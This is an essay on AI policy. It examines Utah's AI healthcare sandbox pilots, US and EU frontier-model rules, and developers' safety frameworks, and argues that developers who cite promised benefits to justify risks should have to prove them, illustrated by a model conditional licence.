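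Utah also promised to track whether patients took their medicine and how the service affected costs. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits". The office had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. It planned to measure most outcomes later, once it knew more about safety.

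Checking safety first is reasonable, but a one-year agreement leaves little time for anything else. It should be fairly easy to measure whether patients collect their medicine, because pharmacies record this and Doctronic already consults those records. The state could compare Doctronic's users with similar patients who renew in the usual way. Better still, it could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and count how many in each half run out of medicine.

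Nolla makes two promises that partly conflict. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI matters most when it gives people care they "otherwise would not receive". Fadul hopes it will free dermatologists from routine acne cases so that they can treat melanoma. But treating a patient saves a dermatologist's time only if that patient would otherwise have seen one, in which case the patient isn't gaining access to care. Nolla could find out which benefit it mostly provides by asking patients, when they sign up, whether they would otherwise have seen a dermatologist.

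The app also checks on patients every week, so Nolla will know whether their acne clears. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told KSL that companies report the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed". But acne often improves without treatment, so the state would need to compare Nolla's patients with patients who saw a doctor.

No specific consequence has to follow if patients don't benefit. The office could let an agreement lapse, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't make an extension depend on whether patients have benefited. The office says it starts "from what could go wrong rather than from what the product promises". That is a good way to protect patients, but it doesn't test whether the product delivers the promised benefits.

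The state's defence of the Doctronic pilot makes this omission more serious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that the value of the data will probably outweigh the remaining risks. This benefit is still only hoped for, and the data will be worth much less if they can't show whether AI renewals help anyone.

### Objections from doctors and security researchers

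In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. The office later set up a joint working group with the board, and it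 now shows the group new proposals before approving them.

The board was right to want to be consulted earlier. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office removed flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine, from Doctronic's list. It also proposed extra screening and regular doctor visits for people on blood thinners. Pavelle describes the original list as "very conservative" because it left out all injectable drugs.

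In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve doctors' oversight. Pharmacists have a more practical worry. An article in Drug Topics (2026) notes that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug.

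Doctronic's AI can see which medicines a patient has collected, but not necessarily recent blood tests or a doctor's notes. In its memorandum, the state admitted that such information matters most for chronic diseases, the conditions the pilot covers, but recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records rather than require it. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring records could exclude the people who most need the service.

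The memorandum adds that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without full records. It is fair to compare the AI with ordinary practice, but one of the memorandum's examples is the emergency refill, a stopgap that a Utah pharmacist may give without a doctor's approval, usually for about 30 days. The AI, by contrast, can renew a medicine for 90 days and then renew it again.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. Nolla's agreement bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm, and companies in the scheme must have insurance or be able to pay claims themselves.

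Outside security researchers who attacked Doctronic's system to test it found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system can't dispense controlled substances. That restriction addresses the fear that people will trick the AI into supplying opioids. The reply is less reassuring about other medicines, because people who attack a system aren't typical users, and a trick that works once can spread online to thousands of people.

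Some critics would accept AI prescribing if AI had to pass a harder test first. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He and others want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before they may prescribe. Licensing exams test doctors on far more than the task that Doctronic's study covered, although doctors, too, can get a licence without proof that their patients get better.

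### What other sandboxes ask about benefit

Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016, and it asks companies whether their idea has a good prospect of benefiting consumers. Most later schemes with a benefit test also require a forecast at the start, but their rules rarely specify what should happen if the forecast is wrong.

| Scheme | What an applicant must show about benefit | If the benefit doesn't appear | Status in December 2026 |
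|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI office | Potential benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks | The office may decline to extend the agreement | Operating, with about 40 further proposals under review earlier in the year |
| US SANDBOX Act | Expected benefits, set against foreseeable risks | An agency may decline to renew the waiver | A bill that Congress has not passed |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Usually nothing | Nothing | Law, but governments have been given longer to set them up |
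| UK AI Growth Lab | Not settled in the original proposal | The relaxed rules end with the pilot | Proposed in October 2025, with a consultation that closed in early 2026 |

European regulators ask for the least from companies in their sandboxes because they also concede the least. A company gets advice from regulators while it develops and tests its system, and if it follows that advice in good faith, they won't fine it for breaking the AI Act. It still has to obey the Act and pay for any damage it causes. The main exception is that a developer who wants to reuse personal data collected for another purpose in the sandbox must be building a system that serves a substantial public interest, such as better health care.

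The UK proposal is closer to Utah's scheme. The government would relax particular rules for a limited time, and could make the changes permanent if a pilot succeeded. If success means only that nothing went wrong, Britain could permanently weaken a rule for a product that helps nobody.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Ten years is longer than the drug Makena was on sale before its confirmatory trial failed. Makena's maker was required to run that trial, but the bill would not require AI companies to run an equivalent one.

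## Making promised benefits count in AI law

Utah asks companies what good their products might do before it relaxes a rule for them under its sandbox program. Laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, rarely require even that. They deal mostly with catastrophic risks, and a developer can comply without showing that its model has helped anyone.

This makes sense as long as nobody uses a benefit to excuse a risk, because regulators don't need to know whether a safe model is also useful. But supporters of risky models do use promised benefits this way, so the law needs a way to test whether those benefits are real.

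### What American rules and bills ask

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first US state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Expected benefits have no formal role in the plan.

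President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process that concerns only models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, so no official decides under it whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

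In practice the government seems to have gone further. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If the criteria are unspecified, people outside the government can't tell whether a promised benefit helped a model get released.

Amodei proposed binding rules for AI in the same June essay where he asked for looser regulation of medicines. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed "unacceptable risks". The proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic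 CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Of those three products, only drugs must be shown to work before they are sold. Airlines don't need to prove that flying is useful because passengers can see whether it gets them to their destination, whereas a patient can't easily tell whether a pill has prevented a stroke. Programmers can likewise judge an AI coding tool by using it, but people who accept a risk of catastrophe for the sake of future cures are more like the patient.

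Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that set a higher bar for government action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals. The draft's test for blocking a model doesn't mention benefits, but a very high standard of proof for danger helps a developer as much as a generous allowance for benefits would.

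Two bills from December 2026 are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would have independent organisations do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

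Hashim and colleagues mention no test of benefit in either bill. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors says that under the act, Americans' safety would never depend "on a company's promise" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But somebody still has to decide how much danger is unacceptable, and an official who expects a model to cure diseases may accept more danger. Even Schiff grants that AI "undoubtedly holds great opportunity for scientific advancement" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

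### The benefit clause in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) openly counts a model's benefits. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the largest developers met this standard. In July 2026 the bill had six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

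Weighing probabilities and magnitudes is sensible in principle, but the definition doesn't specify how much evidence an anticipated benefit needs. An organisation that applies for a licence must explain how it will assess a developer's risk monitoring and precautions, but the bill's list of what to explain doesn't include how to measure benefits.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The developer says there is a 0.5% chance that the model will bring Amodei's 95% cut in cancer deaths forward by a year. That would save 9.5 million lives, or 47,500 in expectation, so the model passes. If the chance is really 0.1%, which nobody could distinguish from 0.5%, the expected benefit is 9,500 lives and the model fails.

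The definition also compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, when the test should be whether a further precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a month of extra safety work would halve the risk of the attack. This would save 5,000 lives in expectation, while delaying the cure by a month would lead to about 4,000 deaths. The work is worth doing, but the bill wouldn't require it, because the model already passes on total benefit and risk. A developer that promises a larger benefit therefore has to take fewer precautions.

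Benefits could also affect the response to emergencies. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the model's benefits. But the organisations that assess models would not have to refer such a model for an emergency order unless its precautions also fell short of the acceptable level. An assessor who believed strongly in the benefits might judge the precautions acceptable and not refer the model.

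Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without subtracting benefits. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make weapons. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

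Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and explains to the European Commission's AI Office why its model meets them. The code doesn't require proof of benefit, but a developer could mention benefits in its explanation. The Commission would then have to decide how much weight to give them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their models.

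One clause of the Act does allow a benefit to justify taking a risk with some specialised high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. A national authority may temporarily allow such a system onto the market before it has passed the usual checks if there are exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. The checks must continue in the meantime. This is much safer than letting a developer cite the benefits of AI in general, because a public authority decides whether to allow a particular system.

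| Rule or proposal | Who assesses the model | Can a benefit excuse a risk? | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The question doesn't arise | Nobody, under the order |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | A qualified third party | Only through the word "unacceptable" | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Licensed private organisations | Yes, if it is large and likely enough | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
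| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No stated benefit test in published comparisons | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Only through the word "unacceptably" | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No formal test, but developers justify their own limits | European Commission |

### What developers' own frameworks count

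The leading developers have also written their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company similarly considers whether it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

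Meta was more open about the trade-off, saying in its February 2025 framework that it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release its models. It described thresholds for particular dangers and ways to test for them, but set no comparable standard of evidence for benefits. A company that wants to release a model is unlikely to judge the model's benefits strictly.

Anthropic has found a more precise way to take benefits into account. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is meant for the work those safeguards would hinder. A cancer laboratory can therefore get help that an anonymous user can't, without Anthropic having to remove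 the biology safeguards for everyone.

This ties the extra risk to a stated use by a known organisation, which is a far better reason to accept the risk than the general hope that AI will cure cancer. But an approved application shows only that someone has a plausible use for the model. When each organisation's access came up for renewal, Anthropic could ask what it had achieved with Mythos that it couldn't have done with Fable. The answers would also show which kinds of access to expand.

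### The case against testing for benefit

The best argument against requiring proof of benefit is that general-purpose tools have too many uses for anyone to list. A regulator in 1980 could not have listed everything the personal computer would be used for. If a developer had to name and prove each benefit of a new model before releasing it, people would never get the chance to discover its other uses.

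Supporters of this view add that customers judge value better than officials do, because people don't keep paying for a tool that is useless to them. Officials have made poor predictions before. In 1980, Massachusetts kept its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because regulators considered it too risky. Amodei mentions what he calls the "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs.

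These are good reasons not to make every developer prove that its model is useful, but they don't help a developer who wants to use a benefit to excuse a risk. Sales show that a product is worth something to its buyers, but not that it is worth the risk to other people, who may get nothing from it. Buyers also can't judge every kind of benefit. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before the FDA found them ineffective.

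Developers also find prediction difficult. Amodei says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for future models, the ones that hardly mattered could easily end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. If a leading developer has this much trouble foreseeing the dangers of its own models, its forecasts of their benefits deserve similar caution.

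### A narrower rule

A fairer rule would require evidence of a benefit only from a developer that cites the benefit to excuse a risk. A developer that shows its model is safe enough would not have to explain to the regulator what the model is for. If a developer argues that its model is dangerous but will speed up the search for new antibiotics, it has already chosen the benefit to be assessed, so nobody has to list every possible use. Officials would judge the evidence for that one claim, which is easier than predicting the future of a technology.

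American pesticide law works somewhat similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency usually doesn't ask for proof that a crop pesticide works, since farmers can find that out for themselves. It does ask for proof when a manufacturer claims that a product controls something that threatens human health, such as germs in a hospital. When the agency decides whether a pesticide's risks are reasonable, it must by law take the benefits into account.

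The strength of the evidence required for a promised benefit should depend on the risk. A modelled estimate might be enough to justify a small, reversible risk. A developer seeking permission to expose the public to serious danger should have results from real use and show what the world would lose without this particular model. Regulators who want to block a model should have to meet the same standard.

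Developers could try to avoid the rule by leaving benefits out of their applications and promoting them in speeches and private meetings. Regulators should therefore publish the reasons for each decision and give no weight to any benefit that isn't in the application. Altman could still predict in speeches that AI will cure cancer, but the prediction wouldn't help OpenAI get a licence.

### What advertising and securities law already punish

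American law already requires companies to have evidence for some of their claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and its *substantiation rule* requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence they need depends on the kind of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing it and what experts would expect. Claims about health generally need scientific studies, and an advertiser who says that tests prove something must have those tests.

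The burden of proof here is on the company. The FTC only has to show that the company lacked adequate grounds for saying its product worked, not that the product fails.

The commission has applied the rule to several AI companies. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado said its tool could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing showed only 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

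Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

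In all of these cases, the claims were about what a product could already do. Forecasts usually go unpunished. A 1995 US law protects public companies from many investor lawsuits over predictions if the companies label them as predictions and warn what could go wrong. The law doesn't protect initial public offerings or stop the SEC from bringing its own cases. Opinions are also hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

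Advertising law leaves similar gaps. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable customer would rely on, and "one day maybe we can cure all disease" is too hedged to prove false. A definite prediction to a buyer is riskier for the seller. In 2024 the FTC sued Ascend, a company that had told customers its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month. But in his post about ten gigawatts and cancer, Altman was arguing for more data centres, not offering anyone a treatment, and the US Constitution gives political argument its strongest protection.

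The law can punish a small company for exaggerating how well it detects AI-written essays, while the head of a large one can promise a cure for cancer without any evidence. There are good reasons for this difference, since punishing people for honest forecasts that turn out wrong would discourage them from making any, and definite forecasts are useful because others can check them. But the law can leave forecasts unpunished and still refuse to accept them as grounds for a licence.

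A written application also makes dishonesty easier to punish. It is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision, and prosecutors took action against Cruise over a false crash report. A developer that falsely told a regulator it had trial results would take a much greater legal risk than one that made the same claim on a podcast.

Hopes for AI can also weaken enforcement by the FTC, the agency that is supposed to check companies' claims about it. In 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past actions for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the commission cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of generating fake customer reviews, partly on those grounds, though the case wasn't mainly about substantiation.

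### A model licence

Some benefits cannot be proved before release because the proof depends on people using the product. A conditional licence can allow limited use while the developer collects the evidence. The example licence below is for an imagined product, and its figures are illustrative.

A company wants to sell an AI that adjusts people's blood pressure medicine at home, without a doctor approving each change. The company admits that the AI will occasionally choose a dose that makes someone faint or damages their kidneys, but argues that better blood pressure control will prevent enough strokes to make up for this. Because the company is using this benefit to justify the risk, it has to prove the benefit.

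| Term | What the licence requires | How the company could game it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named benefit | Better control of blood pressure in adults already taking medicine for it | Promise something easy that matters little | Require the same benefit the company used to excuse the risk |
| Measure | Blood pressure after a year, at least 5 points lower than with usual care | Raise doses too far to reach the target | Also count falls, fainting, kidney injuries and deaths |
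| Baseline | Similar patients, chosen at random to continue with usual care | Recruit at clinics where usual care is poor | Let the regulator choose the clinics |
| Deadline | Results within two years | Recruit slowly, then ask for more time | Refuse extensions for slow recruitment |
| Independent data | A university team collects and publishes the results | Hire a friendly team, or leave out patients who quit | Let the regulator choose the team, and follow every patient |
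| Cap on users | 3,000 patients | Sell the same software under another name | Apply the cap to the software, whatever its name |
| Bond and compensation fund | $21 million set aside before the first patient | Pledge the company's own shares, or dispute every claim | Accept only cash or an outside guarantee, and let an independent panel decide claims |
| Automatic expiry | Permission ends after two years unless the regulator renews it | Apply at the last minute and keep selling during the review | Allow no new patients after the deadline |

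Blood pressure is a well-tested surrogate for stroke, since many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Measuring strokes directly would take far too long under a cap of 3,000 patients. If 1% of patients on usual care have a stroke each year and the AI prevents 15% of those strokes, a one-year trial would need about 64,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial looking for a 5-point difference in blood pressure would need about 180 in each group, assuming typical variation between patients.

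The cap is much higher than 180 so that the study can detect rarer harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular serious injury, the rate of that injury is probably below about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. The cap also limits how many people the AI can hurt if the company is wrong.

A company can change an AI after the study begins, which it can't do with a pill. The company might test a cautious version and then sell one that adjusts doses more aggressively. The licence should therefore cover a particular version. The company could fix security flaws freely, but any change that affected dosing would need new evidence before patients received it.

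### What the bond is for

Suppose the regulator wants the bond to cover $500,000 in compensation for each of 30 seriously injured patients, or $15 million in total. Another $6 million would pay someone else to finish the study if the company abandoned it, as Biogen did with Aduhelm. American mining law already uses bonds this way. Before it digs, a coal company must guarantee the cost of restoring the land, so that the government can do the work if the company doesn't.

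Mining also shows how companies can game a bond. Some states let large coal companies guarantee the clean-up with little more than their own promise to pay. Such a bond is worth little if the company gets into financial trouble. In 2015 and 2016 several of the biggest went bankrupt, and the states had to bargain with them over who would pay.

An outside guarantor could back the $21 million bond, so the company wouldn't need to keep that much in the bank. If the guarantor charged 2% a year, the bond would cost the company $840,000 over two years, or $280 per patient. A guarantor that thought the AI was dangerous would charge more or refuse, so someone with money at stake would be judging the risk. That partly answers the complaint that officials predict badly.

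The company should lose its study bond if it fails to deliver the data, but not if the AI fails an honestly run test. Losing the bond over a failed test would give the company a reason to hide bad results, and would discourage companies from testing risky ideas that might work.

Injured patients should get compensation without having to prove that the company was careless, since it may be impossible to find out why an AI chose a particular dose. The United States has done this for common vaccines since 1988, with money from a small tax on each dose. That programme also protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. An AI company shouldn't get the same protection while it is still trying to prove that its product works.

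Automatic expiry would be the hardest term to enforce. After two years, 3,000 people would be relying on the AI, and some would believe it had saved their lives. The families who defended Elevidys and Translarna show how much pressure a regulator could face. The company should therefore arrange in advance for doctors to take over each patient's care, so that no one would lose treatment when the licence expired.

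### Risks that a licence can't contain

This licence works because the AI harms one patient at a time and the regulator can stop it. The same licence would work much less well for a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A cap of 3,000 users offers little protection if one of them is a terrorist, and no company could post a large enough bond.

Pooling liability could help with disasters that are large but survivable, though no fund could compensate anyone for human extinction. American nuclear operators each carry private insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each a reason to object when a rival took reckless risks. Such a pool could easily pay for $1 billion in damage, the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

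Expiry also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them and run the model themselves. A regulator could end the company's licence but couldn't recall the copies. A developer that cites a benefit to justify publishing a dangerous model's weights should therefore have to prove that benefit first, perhaps by running the model on its own servers for approved users.
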